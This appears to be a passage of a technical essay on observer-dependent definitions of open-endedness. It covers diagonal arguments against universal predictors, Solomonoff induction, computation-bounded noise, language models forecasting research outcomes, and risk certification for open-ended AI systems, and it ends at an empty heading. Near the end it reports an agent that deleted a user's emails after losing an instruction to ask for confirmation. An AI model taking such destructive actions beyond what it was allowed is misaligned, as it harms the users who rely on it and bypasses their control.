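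Hughes and colleagues also suggest methods that need fewer resources, such as using a large language model to judge novelty and learnability. The result would be objective, but it would describe what is novel and learnable to the language model. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that agents which explore without a fixed goal either define what is interesting relative to themselves or get it from a foundation model, and that neither approach checks the results against what people select. Before using a model to judge whether a system is open-ended for people, researchers would have to show that the model's prediction errors resemble people's.

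Stepney and Hickinbotham raise a further objection, which fixing the observer doesn't answer. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any model of its behaviour, and with it any measure based on that model. Suppose an observer of the aircraft system chooses a loss that counts errors in wingspan, weight and speed. If the system starts to design aircraft that repair themselves, this loss won't measure the most important change. A loss that compares complete blueprints would measure it, but would also count trivial differences in how the system draws them.

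Stepney and Hickinbotham's solution, as Channon and colleagues summarise it, is to use general measures first and then system-specific ones. They did this with a simulated chemistry in which an arms race against parasites led to a range of innovations. But designing a measure of self-repair after self-repairing aircraft have appeared would break the rule that the observer must choose the loss in advance. Researchers could reduce this problem by designing the measure on one run and testing it on new ones, so that they couldn't tailor it to the test results. However, a new run might produce innovations that this measure also misses.

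## Whether some systems outrun every observer

The pseudorandom counter has an observer who can predict it, namely the seed-holder. It is tempting to generalise from this in two ways that sound alike. One is that every system has some observer who predicts it, and the other is that some observer predicts every system. With S for systems and O for observers, these are

$$\forall S\ \exists O:\ O \text{ predicts } S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists O\ \forall S:\ O \text{ predicts } S$$

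The two claims differ only in the order of the quantifiers, but the second is much stronger. Each lock can have a key that opens it even if no single key opens them all.

Every computable system has a predictor, where "computable" means that a program could produce the system's artifacts without outside input. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves this with an observer that counts the artifacts it has seen, runs the system's program until it has produced one more, and predicts that artifact. This observer's program is only slightly longer than the system's.

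A system driven by real coin tosses has no such predictor. The definition of open-endedness averages over many copies of the system, and across those copies any fixed list of guesses is wrong about half the time, even if it happens to match one run. To do better, an observer would need information about tosses that haven't happened yet.

No system can be open-ended for every observer. An observer who ignores the history makes the same prediction of artifact T no matter how many artifacts have appeared, so their expected loss never falls and the system is not learnable for them. A system might still be unpredictable to every observer, or open-ended for every observer of a certain kind.

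### A sequence that defeats its predictor

If observers are programs, none of them can predict every computable system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a "universal learning machine".

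Suppose the artifacts are bits, and the observer is a program that guesses each bit from the ones before it. Anyone with a copy of the program can construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the program on an empty history, and make the first bit the opposite of its guess.
2. Run the program on that first bit, and make the second bit the opposite of its new guess.
3. Continue in the same way for ever, always running the program on all the bits so far.

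If an observer is a program that always guesses the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, a second program can run the observer at each step and output the opposite bit. The observer is then wrong about every bit, even though the sequence is computable. For example, if the observer guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie, the second program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

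| Bits so far | Observer's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates between 1 and 0 forever, a pattern a child would soon see. A second program could predict it perfectly by simulating the first and reversing its guesses. But the same construction yields another sequence that the second program fails to predict, and it does the same for any program that combines the two.

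The choice of program settles the whole sequence in advance, so the system doesn't have to react to the observer. The observer can watch from outside, as Hughes and colleagues require.

Stating probabilities instead of making definite guesses doesn't help the observer. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a version of the argument in which the observer considered each new bit no more than 50% likely. The observer's logarithmic loss is then at least one bit at every step, so it would do no worse by always answering 50%. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with a related point from 1985, that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences. For example, the events it considers 70% likely might not happen 70% of the time.

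Putnam wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science, and probabilities that people could work with. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study how these aims conflict when an observer has to judge general statements, such as "this program never prints a 7", as well as the next bit. They prove that if the observer gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, as in a standard framework, then no formula of arithmetic can define the observer's probabilities, so no program can compute them. The most natural way of relaxing the framework makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable.

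### Unpredictable without being open-ended

Putnam's sequence is not open-ended for the observer it defeats. If each guess scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the observer's loss on the next bit is always 1, the maximum. Learnability would require the loss on that bit to have been higher one step earlier, which is impossible. Novelty also fails, because no later bit can be harder for the observer to predict than the next one.

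Logarithmic loss has no maximum, but the result is similar. An observer who gives each distant bit a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit on each, and watching the sequence never brings the loss below that. Only an observer whose long-range forecasts were worse than chance could find the sequence learnable. Putnam's argument therefore shows only that the sequence is unpredictable, which is also true of television static.

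### How complex a good predictor must be

Legg proves that every simple observer fails to predict at least one sequence that is not extremely complicated. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates a sequence. Legg says an observer "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

The program for Putnam's sequence consists of the observer plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the observer. An observer that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence it fails to learn would be one of those it was supposed to learn.

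An observer only slightly more complex than this is enough. For n = 1,000, Legg's construction takes about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code. The observer stores the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that produce output forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all these programs side by side until that many have produced enough output. It then copies the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits it has seen.

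No general method can find such an observer, because working out its stored number would require knowing which programs run forever. Legg also proves that every consistent formal system has a complexity limit above which nobody can use the system to prove that a particular observer learns all sequences up to a given complexity. Legg puts this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. Someone could therefore have an extremely powerful forecaster and be unable to prove how powerful it is.

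The bound applies to observers who must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple observer can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, an observer that always guesses 0 eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complex the beginning.

The time it takes to compute a sequence also matters. Legg describes one short program that learns to predict every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to produce. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches. A machine that performs a billion steps a second and outputs only one bit a day comes within the limit after about two months, so practically any real software that runs without outside input does too. Legg's program fails on some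 computable sequences, but only ones that take longer to compute than the limit allows. After 100 bits, it may need more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps to make its next guess, so observers with limited computing time can't use it.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, on which Hughes and colleagues base their suggestion that reasonable observers would eventually agree, dates from a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. In its simplest version, the observer considers every computable hypothesis about the sequence, including those that only give probabilities. Each hypothesis i has a starting weight w(i), with simpler hypotheses getting more weight, and all the weights together add up to no more than 1. If hypothesis i gives the sequence x a probability μ<sub>i</sub>(x), the observer gives it the weighted total

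$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

After each bit, the hypotheses that gave it a high probability gain weight at the expense of the others.

The method works because ξ(x) is at least as large as every term in the sum. As Sterkenburg shows, the observer's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log<sub>2</sub> w(i) bits, however long the sequence. Suppose the pseudorandom counter's program and seed take 1,128 bits to write down, and the corresponding hypothesis has a starting weight of 2<sup>−1128</sup>. This hypothesis predicts every step correctly and so has no loss. The observer's total loss over the infinite run is then at most 1,128 bits, so the observer gives the true step a probability below one half fewer than 1,128 times.

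If the total loss is finite, the loss still to come must shrink towards zero, so on any deterministic computable sequence the probability that the observer gives to the whole true future tends to 1. If we freeze the observer once that probability reaches 99.9%, its logarithmic loss on any later step is at most 0.0014 bits. The losses could keep rising slightly below that limit, as the errors do in the settling sequence, but almost no novelty remains.

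This result depends on the loss. Suppose the observer forecasts the counter's position under squared error, so that its best forecast is the average over all its hypotheses, and it still gives 0.1% probability to the hypothesis that the counter will only go up from now on. This hypothesis shifts the forecast by about 1 at a thousand steps ahead and by about 1,000 at a million steps ahead. At a million steps, the squared error is then about a million, as large as the expected squared error of someone who knows nothing about the seed. Forecasting the single most likely position would avoid this error, since that position is the correct one.

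When real coin tosses drive the counter, the observer's probability for each step converges on the correct 50%. Its errors then grow the further ahead it predicts, as any other observer's do. So an ideal observer finds the coin-driven counter novel forever, but eventually finds hardly any novelty in a deterministic program.

This result is uncomfortable for Hughes and colleagues, who count AlphaGo as open-ended. If its developers had trained it indefinitely, using pseudorandom numbers and hardware that always behaved identically, an ideal observer would eventually foresee all the later policies. So if ideal observers determine what is open-ended, the coin qualifies more easily than AlphaGo. Hughes and colleagues can avoid this by considering only human observers, but they can then no longer argue that all reasonable observers would agree.

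Ideal observers would not always agree. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff-type predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Convergence is guaranteed only for sequences that come from a computable process, and even then only with probability 1, which still allows exceptions. It is hard to establish whether nature is computable.

Solomonoff induction succeeds on every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out, because Putnam's construction turns any prediction program into a computable sequence on which that program fails. Real observers can use approximations, such as methods based on data compression. Each approximation is itself a program, so it also fails on some computable sequence, and observers who use different approximations can fail on different systems.

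### Systems that outgrow every finite theory

An observer with finite knowledge might fall behind some systems for good. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, study observers that consist of a program and a formal theory, meaning a finite set of axioms. The observer looks at the system once, at time t, and then tries to compute its states up to a later time t′. The system's behaviour is "emergent" for this observer if

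$$K(\text{states up to } t' \mid \text{what the observer has}) > c$$

Here K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y. The constant c allows for the choice of programming language, errors in the observation, and the processing of what the observer knows. Behaviour is emergent if the observer lacks more information than c allows for.

Abrahão and Zenil call this observer-dependent emergence. The missing information, such as the seed of the pseudorandom counter, is finite, so a second observer whose axioms include it can compute the behaviour. Mark Bedau had defined weak emergence as behaviour that can be derived only by simulating the system, and held that this doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Abrahão and Zenil reply that an observer who already has the right information can skip the simulation.

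Their stronger concept, "asymptotically observer-independent emergence", requires that for every observer, every time of observation and every c, there is a time t<sub>e</sub> after which the behaviour is always emergent for that observer. No single t<sub>e</sub> works for all observers, because for any time t′, some observer's axioms include everything the system does up to t′.

One example is an evolutionary model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which starts with a single program. At each step, a random mutation, itself a program generated by coin tosses, turns the current program into a new one. The new program survives if it is fitter. Chaitin proved that reaching n bits of complexity is expected to take on the order of n²(log n)² mutations, so after t mutations the complexity should be at least on the order of the cube root of t.

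An observer who looked only once can account for a fixed number of bits, plus roughly log t′ bits that specify the time. The cube root of t′ eventually exceeds any such total, so Abrahão and Zenil conclude that the model outgrows every observer with probability approaching 1. If all the constants in these estimates were 1, an observer with 1,000 bits would fall behind after about 1.1 billion mutations.

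The other example is a network of randomly generated programs that share their results. If any two programs are only a few links apart, the programs produce more complex output, on average, than they would in isolation. The difference grows without limit as the network expands.

In both examples, the observer looks at the system only once. For an observer who keeps watching, the evolutionary theorem guarantees a much smaller minimum difficulty. With the same constants, it guarantees a complexity of 1,000 bits after a billion mutations, and only one more bit after another three million mutations.

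Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, try to define emergence without an observer. They take a finished record of data and measure how well models of increasing complexity fit it. The record shows emergence if the fit improves in several sudden jumps. But this measures patterns in existing data, so it doesn't settle whether anyone could have predicted them.

### Whether ordinary software could qualify

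The unpredictability in Abrahão and Zenil's examples comes from outside information. In Chaitin's model, coin tosses supply each mutation. In the network, each additional member brings a random program, and the links only spread what the members bring.

The growing record of coin tosses that passed the compression version of the definition would also outrun every observer, because it soon contains more bits than any finite theory can account for. Abrahão and Zenil's definition therefore admits pure noise, and it has no requirement like learnability that might exclude noise. The theorem about Chaitin's model doesn't show that evolution made the system unpredictable, since coin tosses alone would have been enough to do so.

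Chaitin's model also includes a step that no computer can carry out. Checking whether a mutated program is fitter means waiting for its output, but some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all. This step matters less than the randomness, because Abrahão has proved a corresponding result for programs and mutations with time limits.

Abrahão and Zenil write that an observer could compute both examples with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. This seems to overstate what such an oracle can do. It could identify the mutations that never finish, but it couldn't determine which mutations the coin tosses will produce. The observer would also need to know the results of future tosses.

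An ordinary program that runs without outside input doesn't grow in complexity fast enough for their argument, because its code and the number of steps determine everything it does. For a program of 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, a description of the first billion billion steps needs at most those 80 million bits, about 70 more to specify the number of steps, and a small fixed overhead. An observer with the code lacks only the 70 bits, and it doesn't need them if it is told how far ahead to look. If observers weren't told this, the definition would be trivial. Even a clock would outgrow every observer, because later times take more and more bits to write down.

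POET would be such a program if its random mutations came from a short seed. Someone with the seed could run a copy ahead of it, as with the counter, no matter how inventive its environments were.

Software that takes in information as it runs could qualify. If the 10-megabyte program drew a million bits a second from a hardware random-number generator, within 90 seconds it would have taken in more information than its code contains. If it recorded those bits and never ran out of memory, its history would outgrow every finite theory. Its developers could prevent this by replacing the generator with a seeded one. They couldn't do the same with information from users or the web, because an observer would have to predict what people would write.

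## Evidence from observers of unequal strength

The pseudorandom counter's designer built it around a secret seed, so an observer who knows the seed can predict it. Games, laboratories and AI systems rarely have such a secret, so the claim that a stronger observer can forecast what surprises a weaker one needs evidence. The best evidence would be a forecast stated before the artifact appears. An observer who had already made the same discovery, or who understood it only afterwards, did not forecast it.

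### Noise that depends on computing power

Finzi and colleagues measure how much of a set of data an observer can learn and how much remains noise to that observer. The observer can use any program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. The best program minimises the total

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is its expected logarithmic loss. For the best program, the length is the "epiplexity" of the data, S<sub>T</sub>(X), which measures structure, and the loss is the "time-bounded entropy", H<sub>T</sub>(X), which measures noise.

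A thousand coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity, because no program achieves a lower sum of the two than a very short one that gives each toss a probability of one half. A simple repeating pattern scores low on both measures. Giving the observer more time can't raise the sum, since every program that met the old time limit also meets the new one. But more time can let the observer find structure in what had looked like noise, or replace a long program with a short one.

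A good pseudorandom generator is the extreme case. Suppose it stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

$$n-2-n\varepsilon < H_{\text{Poly}} \le n+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{Poly}} \le c+n\varepsilon$$

where c is a constant and ε is the best chance-beating advantage of any polynomial-time test that tries to tell the output from coin tosses. For a good generator, ε is negligible. So if a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, the limited observer faces about a million bits of noise and has almost nothing to learn. An observer with unlimited time faces only the 128 bits of the seed.

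### Cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the present states of that cell and its two neighbours. The networks, of the type used for language models, had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The results differed greatly between three of the 256 possible rules.

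| Rule | The networks' loss during training | Measured noise | Measured structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Falls slowly as computing increases | Medium | High |

Anyone who knows rule 30 can find the final row by updating 64 cells 48 times, which is 3,072 small operations and takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The definition allows any program, so read literally, it implies that rule 30 produces hardly any noise at these computing budgets. But nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues measure what neural networks can learn. They expect this restriction to make little difference in most cases, but it determines the result for rule 30. The experiment shows what is noise to a network that has to predict the last row directly from the first. When the two rows were only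 eight steps apart, a similar network learned to predict rule 30 about as well as possible.

In a further experiment with rule 54, networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted it directly, while others worked in stages, predicting every fourth row on the way. With little computing, the staged networks did worse. The direct networks had to learn the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide, so their epiplexity rose as they got more computing. Above a certain amount of computing, the staged networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself, which is a much shorter program.

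This is fairly direct evidence for the view that prediction depends on the observer. One network can predict rows that are partly noise to the other, and it needs to learn less about gliders and collisions to do so. But the researchers chose a system with a simple rule for the stronger observer to find. With natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computing to usually reveal more structure rather than a shortcut.

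More computing doesn't help if the observer lacks information. Finzi and colleagues hid up to five of 32 starting cells from a network and trained it to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. Its loss settled at the theoretical minimum of one bit per hidden cell, and the computing needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. An observer who could see those cells would have no loss.

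Extra information can also be useless. The Lorenz system is three equations, originally a simplified model of convection, in which small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each "Lyapunov time". Finzi and colleagues trained one model to predict the system's state 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting point given to ten bits of precision, and another without the starting point. The two had nearly identical losses. This is expected because ten bits leave an error of about one part in a thousand, which grows to fill the system's whole range after about seven Lyapunov times. The starting point would have had to be billions of times more precise to help the first model. Both models could still learn which states the system visits most often.

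More computing improves the prediction of ordinary text, but slowly. Finzi and colleagues combine their measure with published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. When computing is scarce relative to the data, the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as T<sup>−0.07</sup>, where T is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing removes about 15% of it, and removing half takes more than ten thousand times as much. The laws also imply an unavoidable loss of about 2.4 bits per token (a word or part of a word). That figure is extrapolated from one family of models, so a different kind of observer might do better.

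### Go and chess

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a strong enough observer could find perfect play with a short program that checks every possible continuation. AlphaZero instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters, which Finzi and colleagues see as structure that a player with limited computing has to learn and an unlimited one could do without. But the time the short program needs grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody can run it to the end. Even if someone could, the program would find perfect play but wouldn't predict AlphaZero's mistakes, which is the same problem the Go oracle had.

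The best-known surprise in Go is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo put the probability that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. Someone who had used that estimate to predict the move would have had a logarithmic loss of 13.3 bits. The estimate was a good forecast of human behaviour, since it implied that people would be surprised. But AlphaGo produced the move itself, so the case doesn't show that anyone outside the system, even a stronger observer than the professionals, could have predicted it.

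A direct test would compare how well professional players and a neural network can predict the play of later versions of such a program from early ones. If the network did much better, it would be predicting policies that surprise people.

The evidence that people understand these programs afterwards is better. Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues (2023) for the claim that people improve their results against AlphaGo by learning from it. Shin and colleagues measured something slightly different, the quality of professional players' moves from 1950 to 2021, as graded by a superhuman program. The moves got better after such programs appeared, and more of them had never been played before in the same position. This supports learnability in a loose sense, but playing better against other people isn't the same as predicting AlphaGo's next policy.

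In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tested learning more directly, using AlphaZero and chess. They searched the network's internal activity for concepts that human games don't seem to contain, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions, which shows that they could apply what they had learned to moves they hadn't seen. But with only four people, the size of the effect is uncertain. None of the grandmasters had forecast the concepts before AlphaZero produced them.

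The simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs are closer to a forecast. Researchers found them by training an opponent against a fixed copy of the program until the opponent won reliably. Amateurs can beat this opponent. So an amateur who can foresee the program's defeat can do so because someone had access to the program, not because of skill at Go. An observer can therefore be good at predicting artifacts without being any good at producing them.

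### Predicting which research ideas work

Research is a harder test than a game because nobody knows all the rules. In an early comparison, Luo and colleagues (2025) used BrainBench, a set of neuroscience abstracts that each come in two versions, one real and one with altered results. They reported that language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, against 63% for neuroscientists. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, point out that this task is fairly easy, since even a small fine-tuned model exceeds 80%. An altered result may also fit badly with the rest of the abstract, a clue that someone forecasting a real experiment doesn't have.

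Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The model reads a description of each idea, without any results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers tested it on later pairs, in which at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The model could search only papers from before that date.

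| Test pairs | Accuracy of the fine-tuned system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 45 on language processing | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| 1,585 from several fields of AI | 77.0% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning |
| 33 unpublished | 63.6% | None |

In the comparison with experts, the system got 29 of 45 pairs right and the experts got 22. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. Human accuracy rose to 60% when the researchers picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, a method that overstates the experts' accuracy. The unpublished pairs are the cleanest test because their results can't have leaked into the training data, but random guessing would do at least as well as the system's 21 out of 33 about 8% of the time. The full set of 1,585 pairs is large enough to show that the system does better than chance on published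 work.

Papers usually report success for their own new method, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same when the older idea won. They also generated 289 descriptions of features the system might favour, such as being specific to one task. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. The system is therefore weaker on results that go against the usual pattern, which are the ones most likely to surprise people, but it still does better than chance on them.

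The unmodified models' score of 51.9% may reflect some skill, although it looks close to chance. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. The same rule makes the fine-tuned system's scores conservative.

It is also unclear how much the results would have surprised the experts. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, but five people choosing by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts therefore had little shared expectation for the results to contradict. Testing whether the system forecasts surprises would require pairs on which the experts confidently agree and are wrong. Wen and colleagues come closest with pairs in which the more mathematical idea turned out to be worse. These pairs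 often misled the experts but not the system.

Later studies suggest that experience with past results matters more than general ability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuned smaller models matched or beat the leading large ones at the same kind of task, using results from public leaderboards in language processing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of experiments on how to train and run AI models, which had used over 171,000 H100 GPU-hours. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27, and could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

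The better forecasts were also useful in practice. When agents could run only a limited number of experiments over several rounds, knowledge from the same setting increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%. Under the Hughes definition, this is evidence of learnability, at least on average.

Agents are worse at forecasting their own experiments. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent reads a new paper, proposes five inexpensive experiments and predicts their results. The predictions were more accurate than a base rate, but the agents' own reading and searching didn't measurably improve them. There was also no evidence that the experiment an agent chose as its best was better than the one it wrote down first. An agent may therefore predict the artifacts it produces little better than a similar model that only reads the proposals.

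*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test in which OpenAI has tried to rule out leaked answers. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished biological results, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. For the model this is a forecast, even though the academics already know the answer. But 21 results are only enough to detect a large advantage, since someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time.

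In all these tests, the forecaster is given an idea or experiment that someone has already devised and predicts only how well it will work. A model could do this very well and still be unable to predict what researchers will think of next.

### Predicting researchers' judgements

Models do much worse when asked which proposals experienced researchers would prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models were close to chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time.

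The human figure is high partly because of how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Researchers' initial preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and only judgements made with strong confidence were counted. The final test also includes only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points, so it measures how well models recognise clear preferences, which most comparisons between proposals may not produce.

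Part of the models' difficulty is specific to the format. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests that it did much worse than chance on the other 18. It also improved from 48% to 60% with more computing time to reason, though most models didn't benefit in the same way. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 couldn't search the web.

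The correct answers on this test are researchers' preferences, and nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a low score doesn't show that a model is bad at predicting results. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a majority vote of experts picked the idea that worked 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model that copied those experts perfectly would have scored 100% on a test like *TASTE* but only 48.9% on the actual results. Researchers who evaluate AI safety proposals may have better judgement, or may be judging importance more than the chance of success, but only the results of the experiments could show how well their preferences predict.

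Wen and colleagues test whether a model can predict the results of an experiment, while Baig and colleagues test whether it can predict what people will think of a proposal. Oversight may need both abilities, because a model can warn people about results they wouldn't expect only if it can accurately predict both the results and people's expectations. AlphaGo made the second kind of prediction when it estimated how unlikely a human was to play move 37.

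### Predicting the ideas themselves

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closest to testing whether anyone can forecast new artifacts before they exist. It gives language models the research literature as it stood in 2025, has them write proposals, and compares these with the papers that the same communities published in 2026. The study covers six models, four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals.

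As a group, the models' proposals included the same tasks and methods that the communities took up, but rarely the same concrete approaches. We would expect this if coarse forecasts are easier than detailed ones, and it fits Popper's argument that nobody could predict the wheel in full without inventing it.

If a model using only what was known in 2025 did closely match a 2026 paper, it would have forecast the paper for readers who hadn't thought of the idea, but it would also have made the discovery first. Forecasting is clearly different from prior discovery when the forecast is of a win rate or the result of an experiment, but that difference disappears when the forecast has to contain the whole idea.

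The models' failures are less informative because *IdeaTaste* asks for good proposals, not predictions. A model might depart from what the community did because it had found something better. The study tested this by having experts review the models' proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This counts against the theory that the models had found better ideas than the researchers, although expected success is again a human judgement and not a result.

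The study doesn't show that the detailed ideas were unpredictable to every observer either. Comparing observers would require asking models and researchers to forecast the next year's papers with probabilities, then scoring the topics, methods and exact approaches separately.

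## Whether unpredictable artifacts mean unpredictable harm

People who oversee an open-ended system may not need to predict its artifacts if they can predict how much harm those artifacts will do, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The definition of open-endedness doesn't settle whether they can predict the harm, because it applies only to what the observer's loss measures.

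### One observer, two losses

Hughes and colleagues intend the loss to represent what the observer finds interesting, which need not include danger. A student might score predictions of a lab's future papers on how well they anticipate the methods, while a safety officer might score them on how well they anticipate the harm the papers could do. The same person could use both losses and find the lab open-ended by one but not the other.

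Two versions of the coin-driven counter show how this can happen. Both start at zero, and each artifact's content is the counter's position. In the steady version, each artifact has a 2% chance of doing one unit of harm, regardless of its position. In the spreading version, an artifact's harm is the square of its distance from zero. The table gives the expected squared errors of an observer who knows how both versions work and is frozen after 100 artifacts.

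| What the observer predicts | 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (both versions) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm, steady version | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Harm, spreading version | 400 | 4,180 | 59,800 | 2,398,000 |

In the steady version, the position is novel but the harm isn't. In the spreading version, the expected squared error for harm is 2[T(T − 1) − t(t − 1)], which increases with T and decreases with t, so the harm is open-ended too. Novel content may therefore come with or without novel harm.

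A predictable hazard can still be unacceptable. If each artifact has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful artifact in a hundred is 87%, and a system that produces artifacts twice as fast does twice as much expected harm in the same time.

Harm can also surprise people when the action that causes it is ordinary. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent in the OpenClaw ecosystem that deleted a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation. Their example of a system that makes scientific discoveries is closer to the spreading version, because a few discoveries might enable dangerous biological agents and the danger depends on details nobody knows yet.

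Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. In the steady version, however, the counter could take larger steps without doing more harm. Whether novelty reduces safety depends on how harm is related to content. If a walker wanders across a map and only the north is dangerous, a fence to the north limits the danger while the walker's east–west position remains open-ended. Sheth and colleagues suggest a similar constraint, which keeps exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, but someone has to know where to set the limit.

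### Risk estimates and failed certification

Sheth and colleagues define risk separately from novelty. Let h(T) be the harm done by artifact T, and let M<sub>t</sub> be the observer's model after t artifacts. In the notation used here, the estimated risk is

$$R(t,T)=\mathbb{E}[h(T)\mid M_t]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a limit ε. Certification fails over time if an artifact passes but a later one doesn't:

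$$\exists\, t<T<T^*:\quad R(t,T)\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ R(t,T^*)>\varepsilon$$

Both estimates come from the same model, so at time t the observer can already foresee the failure. If the spreading counter is at zero after 100 steps, the expected harm of artifact T is T − 100. With a limit of 120, every artifact up to number 220 passes and every later one fails. A regulator could issue a permit that expires at artifact 220.

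A failure that takes the observer by surprise needs a different formula, in which the estimate for the same artifact changes as the observer learns:

$$\exists\, t<t'<T:\quad R(t,T)\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ R(t',T)>\varepsilon$$

At step 100, the expected harm of artifact 200 is 100, which is within the limit of 120. At step 150, the expected harm will be x² + 50, where x is the counter's position at that step. This will exceed the limit if the counter is at least ten steps from zero, which has a probability of about 20%. At step 100, the regulator can't know whether the artifact will still pass at step 150, but it can calculate this probability and schedule an inspection.

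Open-endedness does not imply either kind of failure. In the steady version, the estimated risk is always 0.02, so every artifact passes or none does. Conversely, a program that prints 999 harmless messages and then erases a disk fails the original certification test even if everyone has read its code.

Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about alignment. They write the same condition but replace risk with an "alignment loss", which measures how far an artifact departs from human values. They note that this failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", since it also requires a notion of human values. The risk formula likewise requires a measure of harm, which neither novelty nor learnability supplies. Even when repaired, their derivation of unpredictability concerns the probability of artifacts, not the harm those artifacts do.

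### Forecasting novelty without its content

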